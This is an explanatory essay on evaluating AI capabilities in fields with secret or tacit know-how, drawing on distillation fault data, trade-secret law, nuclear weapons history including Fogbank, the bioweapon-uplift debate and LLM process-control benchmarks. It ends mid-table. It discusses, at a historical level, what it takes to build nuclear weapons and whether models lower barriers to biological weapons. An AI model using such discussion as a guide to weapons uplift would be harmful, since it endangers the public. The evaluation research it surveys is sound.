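# Evaluating AI capabilities in fields whose know-how is secret or unwritten

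## What a capability test needs, and what secrecy takes away

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or is permitted to do. Developers and governments use these evaluations to judge whether a system is good enough for a job and whether it is dangerous enough to need safeguards. A common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Benchmarks mostly draw on public sources, such as exam questions, published papers, open-source code, and experts who are free to discuss their work. Such sources are scarce in chemical manufacturing, industrial process control and weapons engineering, because much of what practitioners know belongs to a company or a government, and some of it has never been written down.

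Even in open fields, benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in the real world. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evaluation gap". The gap is wider where knowledge is secret, because the evaluator lacks some of the materials needed to make a test.

### Tasks, answers, baselines and graders

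A test needs tasks that resemble the work in question and correct answers to score against. It also needs a human baseline (a record of how well people do on the same tasks) and graders who know enough to judge an answer that does not match the key word for word. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that an AI developer should disclose about a test of chemical or biological capabilities, and the list covers all four requirements in some form. The developer should show an example task and state whether it is typical, explain where the grading criteria came from and who checked them, describe the graders and how often they agreed, and describe the people in the human comparison group. If an AI model does the grading, the developer should also state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human graders. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer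 can satisfy every item while describing a poor test.

Test builders often leave out the human baseline even when nothing prevents them from collecting one. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that work with images and text and found a human baseline in 49 of them. Only one report stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider existing baselines too loosely designed and too thinly documented to support firm comparisons between people and machines. A missing baseline matters because a model that scores 70% on a fault-finding test is well ahead of experienced engineers if they score 50% but well behind them if they score 95%.

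Running a distillation column is a harmless industrial example of how all of this goes missing. Distillation separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The vapour rises through a tall column, the more volatile component collects at the top, and a pump sends part of the condensed liquid back down as "reflux". The settings an operator can adjust include heat, pressure and the reflux ratio, which is the flow sent back divided by the flow drawn off as product. Any chemical engineering textbook explains this. Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI system could run such a column, or at least notice when it is going wrong.

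A realistic task would provide sensor readings from a malfunction at a working plant and ask what had failed. According to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025), chemical companies have abundant data of this kind, but academic researchers cannot get them. Researchers also lack the correct answer, because the cause of the failure is in the company's maintenance records or a shift supervisor's memory. A human baseline would require experienced operators to work through the same readings, and those operators are company employees. The people best able to grade the answers are employees too, because a reply such as "the reflux pump is losing suction, so cut the heat first" could be right for one plant and wrong for another.

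Researchers long made do with a substitute, the Tennessee-Eastman Process, a computer simulation of a fictitious chemical plant. Until 2025 it was the only sizeable open dataset for developing machine-learning methods that detect faults in chemical processes. Arweiler and colleagues got excellent results on it, but very poor ones when they tried the same methods on data from a real column, in what they describe as preliminary tests. The simulated readings come from a physical model with some noise added, and real readings are much less regular. The simulation scores alone would have made the methods look nearly ready for a plant.

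The team therefore built its own glass column, three centimetres wide above a two-litre vessel, and ran 119 experiments on it. In many of them the researchers introduced faults on purpose, so they knew the correct answers. Most of the faulty runs have a matching fault-free run, which lets a test count false alarms as well as faults caught. A fair test needs both counts, because a detector that sounds the alarm constantly catches every fault. Experts annotated every run. Arweiler and colleagues argue that such a small plant can still produce most of the kinds of fault that occur at industrial scale, and that a university can vary conditions and document them more freely than a production site can. The argument is reasonable within limits, but a glass laboratory column differs from a plant that has run for twenty years, and knowledge of how the older plant behaves stays with its owner.

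The open records show when each disturbance began and ended and which part of the column it affected. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) used these details to reproduce the disturbances in software and enlarge the dataset. This is a return to simulation, but the results can now be checked against a real column.

### Three reasons why knowledge is not public

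Knowledge may be missing from the public record because it is a trade secret, classified, or tacit. These causes call for different remedies.

The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016, defines trade secrets as business, scientific and technical information of almost any kind, from formulas and designs to methods and computer code, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) similarly requires that the information be secret from people who normally deal with that kind of information, have commercial value because it is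 secret, and have a lawful holder who takes reasonable steps to protect it.

Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful in both the US and Europe, so researchers who build a column and learn to run it have not stolen a trade secret, even if they end up with the same settings as a chemical company. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the US federal appeals court for the western states), allows a novel combination of public information to qualify as a trade secret even if every part of it is generally known. A test that covers the parts one by one would miss the valuable combination.

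Governments restrict classified information by law to people with a clearance. A company can choose to show an outsider its data under a confidentiality agreement, but a weapons engineer can't choose to share classified information this way, and may commit a crime by explaining to an uncleared test writer why an answer is wrong.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. The idea comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his example of the human face. People can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot explain how.

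The sociologist Harry Collins watched physicists try to copy one another's apparatus, and in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) he distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between laboratories through personal contact. Concealed knowledge consists of tricks of the trade that the expert does not want to reveal, or that a journal had no room to print. Mismatched salience covers things that the expert does not realise the newcomer needs to be told, and that the newcomer does not know to ask about. Ostensive knowledge is what someone has to point at or demonstrate, because words and pictures will not convey it. Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that the expert does not know are important, but that a visitor picks up anyway. Uncognizable knowledge resembles the ability to form grammatical sentences in one's own language, which people acquire through apprenticeship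 and practice without knowing how.

Work on sapphire shows that published facts can be of little help. For about twenty years, a Moscow group reported measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. No Western laboratory could match them until 1999, after a Moscow physicist had worked alongside a team in Glasgow. Part of the technique was to hang the crystal from a very short thread. A published diagram showed the short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was only schematic. Collins had earlier found the same problem with a new type of laser. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got one to work from written articles alone.

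In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) later regrouped tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and includes the rules of a language and how to negotiate traffic with other road users. Collins ranks the three as weak, medium and strong by how hard they are to make explicit. Secrets belong to the relational group. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that for Collins they are tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships.

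For testing purposes, deliberate concealment is better grouped with trade secrets and classification, because someone could decide to end it. Trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, facts that an employee has memorised at work may be trade secrets, but the employee's personal skills, talents and abilities are not. The European Union's directive also excludes the experience and skills that people gain in the normal course of a job. So the reflux ratio at which a firm makes its best solvent can be a trade secret, but an operator's sense that a pump sounds wrong cannot, although it is still left out of the test. Arweiler and colleagues recorded some runs with a microphone near their pumps, so an open dataset now includes a little of what an operator hears, but not how the operator would interpret it.

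*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins's scheme confuses a task with a person's knowledge of it, since he counts cycling as less tacit on the ground that a robot might balance by a formula no human rider could use. Whichever side is right about the word "tacit", the example is a useful warning to evaluators that a machine might be able to do a task by another method even when people cannot explain how they do it.

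### Poor performance and unmeasured performance

Secrecy limits the AI systems being tested as well as the tests. Rittig and Kortmann (2025), in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes*, report that chemical companies keep their data to themselves because it is expensive to gather and would reveal what they are working on. Machine-learning projects in chemical engineering typically have hundreds or thousands of experimental data points, while language models have billions of texts and images. Companies seldom share flowsheets, the diagrams of a plant's equipment and streams, so software that reads them has mostly learned from examples in the literature. Rittig and Kortmann attribute both the lack of benchmarks and the slow development of large models to this shortage of data.

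Rittig and Kortmann also estimated roughly how much accuracy models lose when companies don't share data. In federated learning, each company trains a copy of the same model on its own records and sends only the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, to a central server. The server averages the parameters, commonly giving more weight to companies with more data, and returns the result for another round. Rittig and Kortmann simulated this with imaginary companies on two problems, one of which was modelling how a distillation column behaves over time. In these simulations, the jointly trained models were significantly more accurate than those each company trained alone, and could come close to models trained on all the companies' data at once.

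The same arrangement would let AI systems become competent without outsiders being able to see it. Each company in such a scheme typically holds back part of its own data as a test set, so only people inside the companies can score the model on real plant records. An outsider who finds no evidence that AI systems can run a distillation column therefore cannot tell whether the systems are bad at it because the data never reached them, or good at it because they trained on some firm's private records or worked out enough from published physics. Concluding from the lack of evidence that the capability is absent would give false reassurance.

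### Proxies, elicitation and uplift

Evaluators who cannot test the task that matters usually test a proxy, a related task that they can test, as the Tennessee-Eastman simulation stood in for a working plant. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate how a developer might reason from a proxy, using an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The imaginary developer sets a threshold in advance at 60%, the score of human novices. A lower score counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score counts as only slight evidence that it has the skill, and the developer then runs more tests. This reasoning works if the proxy is easier than the real task, which is hard to establish in a secret field because the evaluator may never have seen the real task.

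A capability test also works only if the model performs at its best. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get that performance, through prompts, tools, time and training. A low score can come from a weak model, weak elicitation, or safeguards that made the model refuse, and McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of developers' reports often cannot tell which. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and found the industry weak on this point and on showing example test items. Secrecy also makes good elicitation harder, because outside testers lack material that a plant engineer would give the model before asking it anything, such as the piping diagram and the alarm history.

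Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. To measure it, researchers compare people who have the system with people who have, for example, only the internet, often assigning them to the groups at random. The result depends heavily on who the participants are. The same system might help a newcomer with a textbook a great deal but give a plant's own operators almost nothing, because they already have the manuals and can ask one another.

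## What weapons programmes show about knowledge nobody wrote down

Most tests of AI systems consist of written questions with written answers. How much such a test can show about a system's ability in a secret field depends on how much of the field's knowledge people can write down. Nuclear weapons programmes provide unusual evidence on this because several governments tried to repeat what another had already done, some with the other's documents.

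The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi assembled much of that evidence. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that designers depend on knowledge "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, a government that later wanted nuclear weapons would partly have to reinvent them. MacKenzie reprinted the study almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

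Their argument depends on a contrast between skill and explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on without meeting. Barring a social catastrophe, this knowledge survives if enough libraries hold it, but a skill decays when nobody practises it.

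### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories between 1989 and 1991, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. They asked how people design nuclear weapons and what a designer needs to know, which the staff could discuss in reasonable detail without revealing secrets. They did not seek security clearance or ask about the features of particular weapons.

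By then the laboratories had computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines for modelling nuclear explosions, but experienced people still had to judge when to trust them. One designer said that even modern programs left out "major pieces of physics". Another estimated that they explained at most 95% of the phenomena, and sometimes only half. Staff adjusted the programs to match the results of past explosions, and now and then a program gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

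Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new weapons designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. Newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their designs. One designer tried to write this knowledge down in a textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Secrecy can't explain the failure, because the textbook was classified and could have included secret material.

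Manufacture also depended on judgement. "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication," according to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote. Production plants referred slightly nicked or scratched parts to the laboratories for a decision, and in the late 1980s Livermore's designers were deciding 150 to 200 such cases a month for each weapon system.

The interviewees had a reason to stress their own judgement. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and laboratories that wanted to keep testing could argue that designers' judgement depended on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that some of the testimony was part of the campaign against a ban. But they point out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to promote their programs.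 This is a fair answer to the suspicion of lobbying, though skilled people of every political view may still overrate their craft.

In 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for three years. During that time, laboratory staff came to trust their computer programs more, especially after some senior colleagues left. One interviewee remembered people starting "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. Their confidence had grown while there were no test results to contradict it. An evaluator who relies on a proxy task for years without checking it against the real one is in much the same position.

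### Programmes that had to repeat the work

The first atomic bomb project needed far more than physics. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had also taken on the purification of plutonium. Writing in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that technological skill had proved as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

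Later programmes knew that the task was possible, and some had much more information. The Soviet team had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow. The documents saved the team from pursuing as many approaches at once as the Americans had. Even so, its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that Soviet scientists "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

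Britain had both written knowledge and people who had done the work. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had served at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, so several of them helped compile a manual from memory. But each had seen only part of the project, and they knew what the finished object should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team meant to copy the American bomb but eventually changed the design.

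MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology allows a rough comparison of the five programmes with the best-documented dates.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Began by trying to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
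| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

None of the later programmes was faster than the original, which is hard to explain if a good description is most of what a team needs. But the table also does not show that programmes with more personal contact were consistently faster. Britain had the most contact with experienced designers and still took longer than the Soviet Union, whose scientists had never worked with any. The British had fewer resources, and other parts of their government were slow to release skilled staff, while Stalin gave his programme enormous priority. All five programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken.

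The first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, which also counts against the idea that newcomers without direct experience are likely to fail. Livermore, founded in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests, even though its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's data and diagrams. But it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures were probably due more to ambition than to any weakness in the documents.

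More recent cases are also mixed. US officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. One official said that receiving a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on ...". Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly, bought much of its equipment abroad and had ample computing power, but after some fifteen years it still had no weapon in 1991. One assessment judged that the programme's critical weakness was its lack of skilled personnel. But Iraq had also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981, which forced it to use a harder method of making nuclear material.

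In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of the other things a government needs, including money, specialists in several trades, a test site, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. An outside observer can mistake a shortage of any of these for a shortage of skill.

The histories are therefore good evidence that documents alone did not make the work quick, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of what the physicists lacked may have been ordinary explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. The difference matters for AI because a language model is well suited to collecting facts scattered across other disciplines' textbooks, but has less to draw on where the knowledge exists only in the habits of a few dozen people.

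MacKenzie and Spinardi add that a country can acquire relevant skill from its civil nuclear industry. The well-documented programmes were also all meant to produce more than a single crude device, so they are a poor guide to what a less ambitious group would need, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out an easier route. Their central idea still appears in later work such as Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), which includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

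### Fogbank

The programmes described so far tried to repeat someone else's work, but the United States later had trouble repeating its own. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US stockpile, needed a new supply of it for a programme, begun in 2000, to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead.

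The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the US nuclear weapons programme had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the production plant was gone except for a small pilot plant.

NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, to use the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material in case both failed. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because NNSA had moved the money to other programmes. When it resumed, staff learned that certain techniques had a large effect on the product's quality. NNSA had meanwhile dropped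 the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute NNSA had earlier abandoned, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

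NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that any new production line for such a complex material runs into difficulties, but it conceded that losing experienced staff had made the job harder. It had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, and it described the new material as at least as good as the old.

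The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued in a separate commentary that the audit showed terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. The audit partly supports this reading, because the plant's late opening accounts almost exactly for the year's delay. But the two explanations can both be true, since the late opening did so much damage because staff couldn't simply follow instructions and needed time to practise. The original makers left so few records that the episode can't show whether better records would have been enough.

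The Rocky Flats plant, now closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. Its teams documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory still uses their records to make "more informed decisions", according to the laboratory's magazine (2026). The magazine does not suggest that a newcomer could restart production from those records. The people who read them already work at a weapons laboratory and can ask a colleague about anything they don't understand.

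### The argument that the barrier is overstated

People who assess the danger of AI models have applied similar reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that even if a model can recite a laboratory procedure, a novice would lack the practical skill to carry it out. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and on inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security.

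One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. This is good evidence that such work is possible without an apprenticeship, but poor evidence of how often people succeed, because those who try and give up seldom become case studies. Making an explosive also differs from growing a living organism, so the case does not settle how much skill biology requires.

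Brent and McKelvey also discuss past efforts to document the steps scientists take to produce viruses. If experts can write down what they do once someone asks them to, their knowledge was merely unwritten, the kind Collins calls relational. The nuclear designer who abandoned his textbook is an example of the opposite case. Neither example settles the question for laboratory biology, where trials in which novices attempt the work provide more direct evidence.

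The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes a position close to RAND's. It sees lower barriers as the most immediate danger of misuse, because language models and open biological tools can help inexperienced people find literature and sort out problems. It says these tools can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". If so, Brent and McKelvey could be right about the present even if MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of the past is correct.

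In the 1940s, the Soviet scientists had a written description of the American bomb, but nobody who had worked on that bomb joined their team to answer questions or help them apply it. A chatbot can respond to a description of what has gone wrong and may mention something the user did not know to ask about, so it falls somewhere between a manual and an experienced colleague. But where nobody recorded a technique, as with much of the original work on Fogbank, a model can supply it only by working it out from related knowledge.

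MacKenzie and Spinardi foresaw part of this when they observed that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people systematise skills and build them into machines. They also warned against assuming that later programmes would go the way the early ones had. The Iraqi case persuaded them that, as of 1991, buying equipment had not removed the need for skill. That conclusion was about furnaces, presses and the computer programs of the day, so it does not automatically apply to systems that can hold a conversation.

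Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted said that the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work and uncertainty in biological data are among the things that make rigorous evaluation hard. They did not treat this as a reason to relax, and thought testing was falling behind the development of frontier models, leaving a growing gap between what anyone can demonstrate about the systems and what the systems can do in practice.

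### How to read a score on written questions

If people can learn the decisive skills in a hazardous field only through practice, a model's high score on written questions overstates what a novice could achieve with the model's help, and an evaluator who takes the score at face value raises a false alarm. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the greater danger is that evaluators will dismiss the score because they believe the hard part can't be written down. They would then be falsely reassured, and no written test result could change their minds.

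The importance of unwritten knowledge may also vary within a single field. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees were more confident in explicit knowledge for that step than for designing an atomic bomb. A written test could therefore measure capability reasonably well at one stage of a project but poorly at another.

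The nuclear programmes succeeded through large organisations whose members checked one another's work and divided up problems that no individual could have solved. A test that asks a model one question at a time measures little of this collaboration, whoever is right about tacit knowledge. Such a test may better measure what matters to someone working alone, as the Norwegian did, than what matters to a state with thousands of staff.

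## Chemical process control: testing on disguised and textbook plants

Chemical companies, unlike weapons laboratories, are mostly free to publish what they know about running a plant, but they have little reason to. In the early 1990s, Eastman, a chemical manufacturer in Tennessee, gave researchers the Tennessee Eastman Process, a computer model of one of its processes with some details changed to keep the real one secret. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) presented the model as a problem for developing and evaluating control technology, and it became the field's standard test. Researchers now test language models on this simulated plant, on other simulations, and on textbook exercises.

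### A real plant in disguise

In the simulated plant, four gases, which Downs and Vogel label only A, C, D and E, react to form two liquid products, G and H:

A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

Both reactions give off heat, so the reactor needs constant cooling. A condenser liquefies the product vapour leaving the reactor, a separator removes the liquid from the unreacted gas, and a compressor sends the gas back to the reactor. A stripper then removes leftover reactants from the product. Because the gas is recycled, a disturbance in one vessel can travel round the plant and return to where it began.

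A controller reads 41 measurements and adjusts 12 settings, nearly all of them valves. It has to deliver the requested amount and mix of products despite disturbances such as a change in the composition of the feed. The readings are noisy, and those for chemical composition arrive slowly. The simulation stops if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if a vessel becomes too full or too empty. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, who repaired the code in 2015, report in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* that a run from the original starting point lasts at most 3.16 hours without a controller.

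The letters are part of the disguise. According to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022), Eastman started from an actual process and modified some details to protect its proprietary rights. Comyns, in a dictionary entry, calls the result a theoretical exercise. Outsiders can't compare it with the original, so they can't tell whether the changes made the plant easier or harder to control. Downs and Vogel also listed the causes of several disturbances only as "unknown". Bathelt and colleagues later identified three of them as variations in the steam supply to the stripper, in heat transfer in the reactor, and in heat transfer in the condenser. The disguise protects Eastman's chemistry, but anyone who can read the simulation's code can learn most details of the simulated plant.

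Russell, Chiang and Braatz (2000) noted in *Tennessee Eastman Process* that data from known faults were not public for any large chemical plant. The Tennessee Eastman simulation filled this gap. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as the "de facto benchmark" of the past three decades.

Public plant data are still scarce, although Rittig and Kortmann name fault detection as one of the few areas with notable datasets. Companies' private archives may be less useful for testing than their size suggests, because plants tend to run under similar conditions and the data vary little, so even ten years of records might show mostly normal operation.

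### Three decades of research on one plant

Researchers using the same simulation could still run different tests without knowing it. When the original code ran in modern software, it drew random numbers for both the measurement noise and the disturbances from a single sequence. How quickly it used them up depended on the numerical method the researcher had chosen for solving the equations, so two researchers with different methods could subject their controllers to different disturbances. Bathelt and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the disturbances a separate random sequence. They point out that the chemistry and physics were unaffected and that earlier results remain correct. But a difference between two published scores could be partly due to chance.

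James Downs, one of the problem's two inventors, later co-wrote *An industrial and academic perspective on plantwide control*. Downs and Skogestad (2011) wrote that almost twenty years after the problem appeared, much of the research on controlling whole plants was still not accepted enough to have a profound influence on industry.

Downs and Skogestad do not blame the simulation for this, but their account of industrial practice shows what a simulation leaves out. Control theory usually starts with a process already described in equations. Engineers at a plant first have to work out what the control problem is, which a benchmark does for them. Operators also have to understand the solution, and a score on the simulated plant does not measure whether they would. Downs and Skogestad report that control schemes which steer a plant to the most profitable conditions in an unfamiliar way are hard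 to keep in service, and that engineers at older plants may struggle for years to win operators over.

Low adoption is weak evidence that researchers tuned their methods too closely to one plant, since companies may have rejected good methods because they were complicated. Arweiler and colleagues' fault detectors failed on a real column, which is more direct evidence.

### Textbook problems for language models

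Ye, He and colleagues (*little m*, September 2026) introduced the Industrial Process Control Benchmark, or IPC-Bench. Its 50 standard scenarios come from eight textbooks on process control and chemical engineering, and cover reactors, separation, heating and cooling, and the scheduling of utilities. In each scenario, an AI system reads a description of a process, usually with a diagram, and writes a mathematical model for optimising it. The model needs decision variables (the quantities an operator can choose), an objective (such as the lowest energy cost) and constraints (such as a maximum flow, or the rule that whatever enters a vessel in steady operation must also leave it).

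A program compares each part with a reference answer that experts have checked. For the decision variables, it divides the number of variables that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either. If the reference has five variables and the AI system lists six, of which four match, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The program compares the words and symbols of the objective in the same way. It pairs each constraint the system wrote with the most similar one in the reference. It then uses the similarities to calculate precision P, which falls when the system invents constraints, and recall R, which falls when the system misses some. The constraint score is 2PR/(P + R).

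Ye and colleagues tested two general language models and their own agent, little m. The agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and looks up advice in a collection of 55 entries, some of which the team drew from its industrial projects.

| System | Decision variables | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| little m | 0.733 | 0.518 | 0.418 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.699 | 0.553 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.673 | 0.526 | 0.389 |

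The low figures for constraints may understate the systems' accuracy because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the program can mark down an answer that is mathematically equivalent to the reference but written differently. They therefore also asked eight doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to compare answers to 20 of the problems without knowing which system had written them. Three of the judges specialised in control engineering, and none was a plant operator. Little m won 66% of the votes for overall quality, DeepSeek 18% and Qwen 16%. For constraints, the program's top score went to the judges' favourite in only 60% of cases.

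Ye and colleagues state that IPC-Bench measures the quality of the written models, but not whether a solver could use them, whether they are physically valid, or "closed-loop industrial performance". In closed-loop operation, a controller's decisions change the plant, and the plant's response shapes the next decision. An AI system can therefore get full marks on IPC-Bench without anyone running its answer.

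Ye and colleagues also cannot rule out that the textbook problems were in the language models' training data. They would like to build a companion benchmark from real industrial cases, which would require standardised data, the removal of proprietary information, and agreement among experts on what counts as a good answer. All three systems ran on models from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

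One of their experiments comes closer to the problem of unwritten knowledge. When they removed facts about the process, its operating limits or its controls from the problem descriptions, little m's constraint score fell from 0.418 to 0.314. The score recovered to 0.423 when they let it question a simulated user, who revealed a missing fact only if the question was relevant to it. This is similar to an engineer visiting a plant and asking what the drawings leave out. But the simulated user had every answer ready in writing, while a real operator may be unable to put the answer into words or unwilling to share it.

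ChemEBench, an earlier test, covers chemical engineering more broadly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built it together with ChemELLM, which they describe in *A large language model system for the field of chemical engineering technology* as the first language model made specifically for chemical engineering. They started with a general model, Spark-70B, and trained it on 19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of chemical engineering text and on 2.75 million further examples. The benchmark has three levels: basic knowledge, advanced knowledge, and professional skill, which includes solving problems in real-world scenarios.

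Zhang and colleagues report that ChemELLM outperformed mainstream language models on key chemical engineering tasks, but they give no scores. The same team made the model and the test, so both may reflect one view of what a chemical engineer needs to know. Even a hard question about a plant requires only a single answer, whereas someone running the plant has to deal with the effects of each decision for hours or days.

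### AI agents on simulated plants

Simulations let evaluators observe those consequences. Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, tested language models on the routine job of tuning a controller. Most control loops in chemical plants use a formula with three terms:

u = K<sub>p</sub>e + K<sub>i</sub>∫e dt + K<sub>d</sub> de/dt

Here e is the gap between the target and the measurement, and u is the controller's output, such as a valve position. The three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to the present gap, its sum over time, and its rate of change. Plant engineers often adjust these constants by watching how the process responds and drawing on experience.

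Shou and colleagues tested models on 200 simulated processes, each a simple equation with a time delay. To succeed, a model had to choose constants that made the process settle within 5% of its target, overshoot by less than 15%, and end up less than 1% away. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, which received feedback on failed attempts, succeeded in 75% to 89% of cases. A far smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 94% on its first attempt after training on similar simulated processes. Such a model could be an inexpensive tuning tool, but it is unlikely to know more about chemical plants than the large ones, so the score measures a narrow skill.

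Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, set a broader task. Alhazmi works for SABIC, a Saudi chemical company, but used the public Tennessee Eastman simulation. Language models acted as control-room supervisors over ordinary controllers and could not move valves directly. The models could change nine target values, switch on extra control loops that engineers had designed in advance, start an approved procedure such as a production cut, shut the plant down, or do nothing.

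Each system had 39 runs of 48 simulated hours, covering 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise each. In 15 runs, the right response was to leave the plant alone. In another 15, basic control let the reactor pressure rise until the plant shut down. The remaining nine involved a change of product mix that basic control could not follow.

| System | Completed 48 hours (of 39 runs) | Needless interventions (of 15 runs) | Correct final diagnosis | Average output (m³) |
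|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Script of nine rules | 39 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
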